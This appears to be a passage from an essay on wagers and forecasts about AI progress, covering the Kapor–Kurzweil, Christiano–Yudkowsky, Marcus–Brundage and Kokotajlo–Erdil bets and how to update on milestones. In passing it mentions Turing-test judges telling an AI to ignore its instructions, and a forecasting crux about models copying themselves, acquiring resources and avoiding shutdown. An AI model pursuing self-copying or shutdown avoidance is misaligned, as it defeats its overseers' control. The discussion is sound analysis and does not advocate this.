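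Forecasters favoured Kurzweil even before the fifteen-minute results appeared. In July 2025, Manifold users gave him a 60% chance of winning on the question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* In October, Metaculus users gave him 85% on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, which Barnett (2020) had opened. The bet has three years left to run.

Kapor and Kurzweil each explained in 2002 why they expected to win, and later evidence has weakened both explanations. Kapor thought a judge could expose a computer by asking about human experience, because much of what people know from having bodies and feelings never gets into books. In the 2026 study, questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the AI, perhaps because people have written so much about them. Judges who typed nonsense or told the AI to ignore its instructions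 did much better. Kurzweil expected success to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, but the models that passed the short tests learned mostly from text.

Kurzweil also argued that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without full human intelligence. That claim will still be in doubt if he wins the bet, because people in the study paid more attention to style and personality than to knowledge or reasoning, and they often took ignorance as a sign of being human. A computer could fail because it knew too much or because its developer had never trained it to impersonate anyone.

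### Eight per cent against sixteen

Most disagreements about AI are less stark than the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated the pace of AI progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They looked for a nearer event they disagreed about and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's figure was at least 16%, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

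They staked only their reputations. At even odds, both of them should have bet against gold, so a simple bet of the kind Long Bets offers could not have expressed their disagreement. They used the log score instead, which grades a forecaster on the probability they gave to whatever happened:

log score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and everyone else scores below zero. Scores are in bits, and a forecaster who is one bit ahead of another gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did.

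| Outcome | Christiano's score | Yudkowsky's score | Who gains, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | −3.64 | −2.64 | Yudkowsky, by 1 bit |
| No gold | −0.12 | −0.25 | Christiano, by 0.13 bits |

The gains are lopsided because both men thought gold was unlikely. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained little, since Yudkowsky also expected that outcome. The log score also rewards honest forecasts. Someone who thinks the probability is 16% but announces 30%, hoping for a bigger win, lowers their expected score by about 0.08 bits.

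In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano agreed that he had lost. Yudkowsky gained one bit, but he had given the outcome only a 16% chance, and a commenter who had posted an estimate of 30% scored 0.9 bits better than he did.

One bit is also a small amount of evidence. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. When a reader objected that even this change was far too large, Christiano largely agreed, since neither man had thought about the question for long. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he would gain an average of 0.05 bits from each question of this kind. He would need almost ninety independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in his favour.

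Christiano had written down beforehand how gold would change his other beliefs. He expected his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to rise from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds. He thought he might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI transforms the world very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the result would have little bearing on other questions, such as how far to trust trends or whether progress is smooth in fields where many people already work. When the result came in, one reader said they had lost track of what the two had been arguing about.

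Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the Olympiad medal revealed little about AI's abilities. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and AI had already solved a problem rated 30 in a similar contest that spring. The sixth was rated 50, as only two other Olympiad problems had been since 2000, and neither company's model solved it. The models therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability, though Epoch AI was impressed that they solved five problems without a logical gap in a single submission.

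Christiano had pointed out in 2022 that AI would get four attempts and that one of the four contests might well be easy. He said his estimate for gold depended mostly on getting an easy contest, which is why he gave only a 4% chance to a separate prediction that AI would solve the hardest problem. AI did not solve that problem in 2025.

But Epoch AI was writing for people who had followed the models up to the week of the contest. For someone whose expectations dated from 2021, the medal was a big surprise, though most of the evidence had come out gradually by July 2025.

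### An offer to people with short timelines

A post on the forum LessWrong claimed in 2022 that there was more than a 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated and invited its supporters to bet. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed these milestones:

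- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, the set of exam questions mentioned earlier
- a training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that can wash dishes and put them away without breakages, nearly as fast as a person
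- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Matthew and Tamay offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of the events on a list would happen by the end of 2025, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Two people accepted the bet.

A list like this is riskier than it looks to the person betting against it. Suppose each milestone has a 20% chance and they are all independent. The chance that no more than one happens is:

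0.8^7 + 7 × 0.2 × 0.8^6 ≈ 0.58

So the sceptics had only a slight advantage even if each item had just a 20% chance of being achieved. At 25% each, their chance of winning drops to 44%. AI milestones tend to arrive together, which helps the sceptics. If all seven depended on the same breakthrough, and that breakthrough had a 20% chance of happening, the sceptics would have an 80% chance of winning.

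Scores on MATH rose sharply within months of the offer, which led Barnett to look at the problems himself, and he found them easier than their reputation suggested. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about half, but moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. By November 2022 he expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline. Both paid, and one of the winners kept the option of returning the money if AI progress unexpectedly slowed.

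Barnett and Besiroglu were right to concede. The mathematics and exam milestones were met, although some three years after the offer the dishwashing robot and self-driving Tesla milestones still had not been. The result shows that they had expected test scores to rise too slowly. Defenders of the original post also regard it as a vindication, but the post was about danger, which none of the milestones measured. Barnett later wrote that the bet had been a serious mistake even for someone with medium or long timelines, because he had not thought hard enough about the individual milestones.

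Besiroglu has since bet on the other side. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection by Taylor, who blogs as jessicata, lists his bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI will write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at $100,000 or less per paper. Besiroglu got odds of 3 to 1, so the bet is worthwhile for him if he is more than 25% sure of winning. Barnett had lost a bet about benchmarks but evidently still did not expect the economy to be transformed soon. He predicted in 2025 that American economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year up to 2029.

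### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to make their list harder to satisfy with test scores alone. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
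4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
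10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel chosen by both men will decide, and it can take months and consult anyone. AI can count as able to do a task that nobody has tried if the task would be feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten separate systems would not count.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs this much confidence to break even:

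20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

Marcus would expect to break even if he thought AI had a 9% chance of falling short. He is no doubt far more confident than that, and the two men added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate their own stakes whatever happens, so the winner picks the charity but saves no money.

AI can fail at most two tasks, so it must manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel items. If AI were certain to do the other seven and had an independent even chance at each of these three, Brundage's chance of winning would be 87.5%, still less than he needs. One reader commented that such feats went beyond AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

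Forecasters agreed, giving Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Those forecasts are old, and AI has since become much better at unfamiliar puzzle games and at writing computer-checked proofs. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might also help Brundage with the Nobel item, but only if the judges accept a mathematical proof as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery. AI has made no comparable progress with novels or screenplays.

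The bet has about thirteen months to run, and Marcus has not softened his position. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that he told a Dubai conference in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding.

Both men agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it had not. Brundage would lose the bet if a system could do the work of almost every lawyer, programmer and accountant but wrote only competent, forgettable novels and films and made no great discoveries.

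### Why forty-year bets are rare

None of these five bets lasts longer than 27 years. One reason is that money tied up in a bet could be earning a return somewhere else. A trader in Manifold's market on the Olympiad question thought the price was badly wrong but complained that correcting it would lock up his money for years. The site's staff discussed lending traders back part of the money they had bet.

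By the time a forty-year bet is settled, the loser may also have died, gone bankrupt or stopped answering messages. Two bettors who are forty today would be eighty in 2066. In a wager that Baer and colleagues describe, Jay Olshansky and Steven Austad bet on whether anyone born by 2000 would live to 150. The answer may not be known until 2150, so a panel will decide and the bettors' heirs will collect. Each man put $300 into a fund that they hoped would grow to $500 million, which would take a return of about 9.5% a year for 150 years. At 7%, the two deposits would grow to roughly $15 million.

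Long Bets collects the stakes at the start in case a bettor dies or fails to pay. Each side donates the same amount, now at least $200, to the Long Now Foundation, which invests the money and pays it to the winner's chosen charity, according to Long Bets. Because the stakes are donations, American bettors can deduct them immediately. The foundation keeps in touch with the bettors and settles the result if they disagree.

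In return, the foundation keeps half of the investment growth. jefftk calculates in *Long Term Bets* that this is about 41% of the final sum after thirty years, assuming a 6% annual return before inflation. After forty years it would be 45%.

That makes a long bet unattractive to anyone who mainly wants to help a charity. Suppose $1 grows to G dollars by the deadline. A donor who invests it in a charitable account can give away G. A donor who bets it and wins directs both stakes plus half of their growth:

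2 + (2G − 2) / 2 = G + 1

The bet does better on average only if the donor's chance of winning is above G / (G + 1). In *long bets by confidence level*, a donor bets $1,000 for ten years with investments returning 7%. Winning would send about $2,967 to charity, against $1,967 from saving, so the donor needs to be 66% sure. The same return gives these figures for other periods:

| Length of bet | Growth of $1 | Confidence each side needs |
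|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.14 | 53% |
| 10 years | $1.97 | 66% |
| 20 years | $3.87 | 79% |
| 27 years (Kapor and Kurzweil) | $6.21 | 86% |
| 40 years | $14.97 | 94% |

For a forty-year bet on general-purpose AI to appeal to both sides on these terms, the believer would have to put the chance of its arrival above 94% and the sceptic below 6%. Someone who shared the LEAP experts' estimate of 60% would find neither side appealing. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern likewise finds that longer bets are less likely to beat saving the money and giving it later. People who bet for publicity can ignore this, and many probably do when each side stakes $200.

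A problem peculiar to bets on AI is that someone who bets on AGI arriving may win in a world where money hardly matters. If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect the winnings. If it makes goods and services extremely cheap, an extra $1,000 may be worth little to the winner or to a charity, so donating the winnings doesn't solve the problem. Let w be the value of a dollar after AGI arrives, divided by its value if AGI doesn't arrive. At even odds, the bettor breaks even if the probability of AGI is 1 / (1 + w), which is 80% when w is a quarter. So someone may turn down an even bet and still sincerely believe that AGI will probably arrive.

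Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when they discussed betting on economic growth before a possible catastrophe. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky once the end of the world looked close enough, but found it unsatisfying to hold back the money until just before then.

### Paying the pessimist first

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by then. Yudkowsky was paid first because he could not collect or spend his winnings after the world had ended.

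The bet works like a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Caplan's $100 becomes $200 after thirteen years, which amounts to interest of 5.5% a year after inflation. If he could have earned 4% elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $167, so he breaks even when the chance of being repaid is 167/200, or 83%. The terms therefore suit both sides if the lender thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 17% and the borrower thinks it is above 17%. Ignoring interest would put the dividing line at 50%.

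The same arrangement could work for general-purpose AI by 2066, with the believer putting the probability at 60% and the sceptic at 10%. The sceptic pays the believer $100 now, and the believer promises to repay a larger sum, adjusted for inflation, if AGI has not arrived by the deadline. At 4% a year, $100 grows to $480 in forty years. The sceptic thinks repayment is 90% likely, so needs a promise of at least $480 / 0.9, or about $533. The believer thinks it is 40% likely, so can promise up to $480 / 0.4, or about $1,200. Both should accept any sum between those two figures.

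The sceptic pays first and so bears all the risk of default. A sceptic who sees only an even chance of collecting from a believer in their eighties, or from their estate, will want at least $1,067 in return. The believer could put up a house or an investment as security, but that would tie up wealth for forty years, and the believer agreed to the bet to have money to use now.

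## Reviewing the disagreement before the date arrives

Two people who disagree about whether general-purpose AI will arrive by 2066 can start testing their views long before then. They can choose a milestone, an earlier event that both accept as evidence on the question, and write down how much each will change their estimate if it happens and if it doesn't.

### What one milestone can do

Suppose A gives general-purpose AI a 90% chance of arriving within forty years and B gives it 30%. They choose something that could happen by the end of 2030, such as several firms handing an AI system the whole of an accountant's job. Both think this is 70% likely by then if general-purpose AI is coming within the forty years, and 20% likely if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives their new odds:

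new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AI is coming / chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 70/20, or 3.5, if the milestone happens, and 30/80, or 0.375, if it doesn't. A starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour and B with odds of 3 to 7.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| The milestone happens | 97% | 60% | 37 points |
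| The milestone doesn't happen | 77% | 14% | 63 points |

Reaching the milestone brings A and B much closer, and missing it makes both more sceptical but leaves them slightly further apart. Both should still expect the gap to narrow on average. A gives the milestone a 65% chance and so expects a gap of about 46 points afterwards, while B gives it 35% and expects about 54.

Both people multiply their odds by the same number, so A's odds stay 21 times B's whatever happens. Their percentages come together only when strong evidence, or a lot of weaker evidence, pushes both towards 0% or 100%. After three successes with a ratio of 3.5 each, B would be at 95% and A above 99%. After five failures, A would be at 6% and B below 1%. A single milestone could have a similar effect if it were nearly impossible without general-purpose AI on the way. If the chance of reaching it without such AI on the way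 were 2% instead of 20%, one success would raise B to 94%.

All this assumes that A and B agree on the likelihoods, and reaching that agreement is often the hardest part. If B thinks the accountant milestone is 60% likely even when general-purpose AI isn't coming, a success raises B's estimate only from 30% to 33%. A's estimate still rises to 97%, so the gap grows to 64 points and each may think the other is ignoring the evidence.

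Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo ran into this problem in an online discussion of their forecasts. Cotra had expected AI assistants that could book flights and reserve restaurants to arrive before AI could manage coding tasks of an hour or more. She counted the faster-than-expected progress in coding as evidence for short timelines, and the lack of working assistants as evidence for long ones. Kokotajlo had never thought that superintelligence in 2027 required working assistants in 2024, so he learned very little from their absence. If they had written down likelihoods first, they would have known in advance that only Cotra considered assistants a milestone.

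### What quiet years prove

Each year that passes without general-purpose AI is evidence too, though not much. Compare someone who thinks the yearly chance of arrival is 1% with someone who thinks it is 10%. The first expects to get through ten years without arrival 90% of the time and the second 35% of the time:

0.99^10 / 0.90^10 ≈ 0.904 / 0.349 ≈ 2.6

Ten quiet years therefore favour the lower rate by about 2.6 to 1. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a 72% chance. Each quiet year multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so reaching 20 to 1 would take 32 years, even though one rate is ten times the other. If A and B's milestone happened, it would outweigh the evidence from thirteen quiet years.

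A's and B's views are harder to separate this way. If each assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, A's 90% implies about 5.6% a year and B's 30% about 0.9%. Ten years without arrival would then favour B by only 1.6 to 1.

Counting the years that pass without general-purpose AI also leaves out how much progress was made in them. A decade in which AI took over most office work without quite meeting the definition would count the same as a decade in which research stalled. Milestones would distinguish the two.

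### A search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt so far to find good milestones for a dispute about AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would shift their views, and it published the results in 2024. The dispute was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

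In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two groups of eleven people. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

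Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour each for four questions.

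The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain well why the gap remained.

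The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, a concerned participant they call Yael and a sceptic they call Blake:

| | Yael | Blake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
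| METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| METR doesn't find them | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 points |

Yael thought a positive finding 31.5% likely and Blake 15%. Using a compromise probability of 22%, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, to 21.5 points. The numbers in the table give 21.7 points, a 4.5% reduction. A and B's forecasts moved closer when their milestone happened, but Yael and Blake's move closer only when theirs doesn't, because both start near the bottom of the scale.

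The crux is weak because neither Yael nor Blake would learn much from it. A positive finding would multiply Yael's odds of catastrophe by about 1.5 and Blake's by about 1.1. Yael's odds start out about 150 times Blake's, so one piece of evidence this weak could not close the gap.

Some of this was unavoidable. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because the average of the possible future forecasts has to equal the present one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if a single question were expected to bring two people's forecasts together, they would probably disagree less already.

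Several popular indicators were nearly useless. The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% or more up to 2030. AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 would barely have changed their forecasts either. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, but success would have left the sceptics' median forecast at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence about how fast AI is improving, but the two groups' disagreement was mostly about other things.

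Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If leading alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, the median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate, so the news would have driven the two groups further apart.

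Readers of the summary disagreed about what to conclude. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent. Another agreed but replied that a long theoretical argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. Both points apply to general-purpose AI, but less strongly, because trends in what AI can do now provide a good deal of evidence that isn't theoretical.

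The project is only an indirect guide to disputes about arrival dates. The two groups hardly disagreed about whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They differed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A dispute about whether AI will reach some level of ability by 2066 should be easier to test with nearer events, because those events can be measures of the same ability.

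*Risk Analysis* has since published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. People in other fields report more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The scholars were judging their own open-mindedness, so the true share who changed their beliefs may be lower. Many of them could also run a study together and look at the result, which nobody can do for the year 2100.

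### Trees of questions

A crux that closes 5% of a gap would be more useful if ten such cruxes together closed 50%. Rosenberg and colleagues could not tell whether the effects add up this way, because they hadn't asked participants what they would believe if several surprising things happened together.

The institute has a separate method for questions that depend on each other. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions. The first question might concern 2030, and each possible answer leads to further questions about later years, with probabilities that depend on the earlier answers. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Its final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100.

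A and B could use a tree to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose they add a second milestone for 2040, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5 if considered alone. If the two milestones were independent, B would go from 30% to 84% after both succeeded. But a success in 2030 would make a success in 2040 more likely whether or not general-purpose AI was coming. Suppose that after a success in 2030, the chance of a success in 2040 is 90% if general-purpose AI is coming and 60% if it isn't. The second success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and B ends up at 69%.

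Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the final question to the public, along with the four nearer questions the study had found most informative. It also asks for pairs of forecasts, one assuming the nearer event happens and one assuming it doesn't, so readers can see how much weight forecasters give each event. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends this approach for very long-run questions, where a market can't be relied on to produce a decent forecast. Even if people never agree on a probability, they can find out which branch of the tree they disagree about.

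### Fixed dates for looking again

People tend to review their forecasts after impressive news, and may let disappointing years go by without comment. A schedule fixed in advance avoids this. Four existing reviews show different ways to do it:

| Review | How often | What it records | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks's scorecard | Every year until 2050 | Events with dates | Brooks |
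| Stanford's AI100 | Every five years | Answers to standing questions | A panel of experts |
| AI Futures Project | About every quarter | Probabilities for each date | The forecasters |
| *Hurtling through 2026* | Once, after seven months | Tasks at 80% and 20% | The forecaster, with help from AI |

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a given date and that others wouldn't happen before one. For example, he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog wouldn't arrive before 2048. An earlier arrival could prove that prediction wrong, but it will still be correct if no such robot exists in 2060. The list is easy to check because Brooks rarely has to interpret it. But he gave dates without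 probabilities, so readers can't tell how surprised he would be to miss one or calculate a likelihood ratio from the results.

AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, published its third report in 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, explains that the panel answers twelve standing questions and compares developments with the previous panel's assessments. The study can outlast any of its members because it replaces them, which matters for a forty-year dispute. The 2026 panel concluded that few people had predicted five years earlier where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. This is a reason for A and B to review their disagreement more often than every five years, which would allow only eight reviews before 2066.

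The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts far more often. During 2025 its forecasters shifted to later dates, and Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2028 to about 2030. In April 2026, however, Kokotajlo and colleagues shifted to earlier dates for the automated coder, their model's first milestone. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

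It is a good sign if a forecaster's date moves earlier in some revisions and later in others. A forecaster who expects the next revision to be earlier should make it now, so revisions that always go the same way suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have moved only earlier since 2016, although different people answered each time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also published their reasons, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. In April they switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, added three new models, shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, and lowered the horizon that Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the new models, helped confirm the faster trend, and impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the requirement. His impression may be partly separate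 evidence, since a model can be more useful at work than its measured horizon suggests, but the group may have counted one good model more than once.

The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) provides an example of a mid-year check. In mid-January its author chose two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing one during the year and about a 20% chance of managing the other. By 13 August AI had clearly managed two of the ten, solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad and playing Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old. It had probably managed a third, a simple visual novel, and the author counted a publishable mathematics paper as achieved in spirit. AI had not planned a wedding, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

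The author concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of milestones reached can't by itself support such a precise figure. The January forecasts imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly, and the actual number is between two and four, depending on how strictly one judges. The evidence for faster progress comes mostly from mathematics, where AI was clearly ahead of the forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

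The author also declined to raise the probability of more extreme events automatically, partly because the tasks had to be easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. That is a sound reason for caution, but it was just as true in January. A forecaster who decides afterwards how much a result should count can always find a reason to keep the original forecast, so it is better to write the likelihoods beside the predictions.

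How often to review depends on how soon the event might come. Sarma and colleagues point out that annual assessments will be too slow if AI's most important abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend agreeing on triggers for an immediate reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI doing more than half of AI research. A and B could meet whenever AI reaches one of their triggers, and also every January so that they discuss the years in which nothing happened.

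### Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil carefully compared their views in a public written exchange about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 and Erdil's was 2073. So Kokotajlo thought such a system would probably arrive within forty years, by 2063, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't.

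They disagreed even more about what would follow. Kokotajlo's median forecast for when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy was 2031, and Erdil's was 2177. Kokotajlo therefore expected about four years between the two events, and Erdil about a century.

Over dinner they also found a milestone that they expected at different times. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for experiments on AI models. He thought that within four years AI would probably be able to replace the engineers he would need, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen years. They agreed that Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if AI reached the milestone within four years, and that Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't.

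This is a good milestone because both outcomes matter and Kokotajlo can easily judge the result. It lacks likelihoods, so it doesn't settle how far either man should change his view. About a year of the four remains, and the test looks close to being met. OpenAI's automated research intern already runs experiments while people choose the priorities, which is much the same division of labour as in the test.

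By November 2026, when they met again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil's median for "full automation" was 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their own research in 2027. The gap between their forecasts had shrunk from 46 years to about 13, almost entirely because Erdil had moved his earlier. Both now expect their targets to be reached well within forty years.

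The passage of time alone should have moved them the other way. Around the time of the first exchange, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, or 45% in all. Erdil's median of 2073 implies about 4% over those three years, if the yearly chance was constant. With 2026 almost over, the lack of AGI favours Erdil's forecast by 0.96 to 0.55, or about 1.7 to 1.

AI's progress in those years favours Kokotajlo much more strongly. In Erdil's 2023 scenario, individual AI companies earned around $30 billion a year after ten years. Within three years, Anthropic was earning at more than twice that rate. In a later comment on the exchange, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already judged that progress was substantially faster than in Erdil's scenario, though he also thought Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024. Kokotajlo replied that his own scenario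 had been a thought experiment, and that his median had been about a year later.

Erdil's two dates are for different events, so the 33-year change is only approximate. The 2023 question asked when AI would be *able* to do nearly all remote jobs. If "full automation" in 2026 also covers physical work, it is a harder target, so Erdil's median for the original question should now be 2040 or earlier, a change of at least 33 years. If it means something narrower, such as automating office work, the change could be smaller. The choice of target matters a lot, since *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060.

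Kokotajlo's target has also changed. In 2023 he was forecasting AI that could do nearly all remote jobs, and he now expects AI research to be automated in 2027. He thinks broader abilities would probably follow quickly. Patel writes in his summary that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, which is a little stronger than what Kokotajlo said at the start of the debate.

Erdil and Kokotajlo's main remaining disagreement is whether AI can greatly speed up its own improvement without more computing power, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. If Erdil puts the chance of this over the next three years at 20%, the top of his 10% to 20% range, and Kokotajlo puts it at 50%, such a speed-up would favour Kokotajlo's view by 2.5 to 1, and three years without one would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Both accept that the difference in probability isn't huge.

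Erdil and Kokotajlo ended the debate with predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are easy to check, but they would do little to show which of them is right, because someone who expects superintelligence next year presumably expects machines to fold laundry too. If Kokotajlo gave the laundry prediction a 90% chance and Erdil gave it 75%, its success would favour Kokotajlo by only 1.2 to 1, even though Erdil made the prediction.

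The automation of AI research would be a better test of their disagreement, if they could agree on how to recognise it. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 55% chance of happening in 2027 and Erdil gives it 10%. If it happened that year, the result would favour Kokotajlo's view by 5.5 to 1, and if it didn't, the result would favour Erdil's by 2 to 1. Erdil's figure is a guess, because the 10% to 20% he gave was for an explosion, and a company could automate its research without setting one off. Experiments might still take as long, and the pace of progress might only double.

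Kokotajlo and Erdil could therefore ask METR to repeat its assessment at the end of 2027 and estimate how much faster AI is improving for each unit of computing power. METR's first estimate, published in November 2026, was a speed-up of 1.9 times at one company. Before METR begins, each of them would need to write down the probability that the new figure will be below 3 and the probability that it will be above 10.
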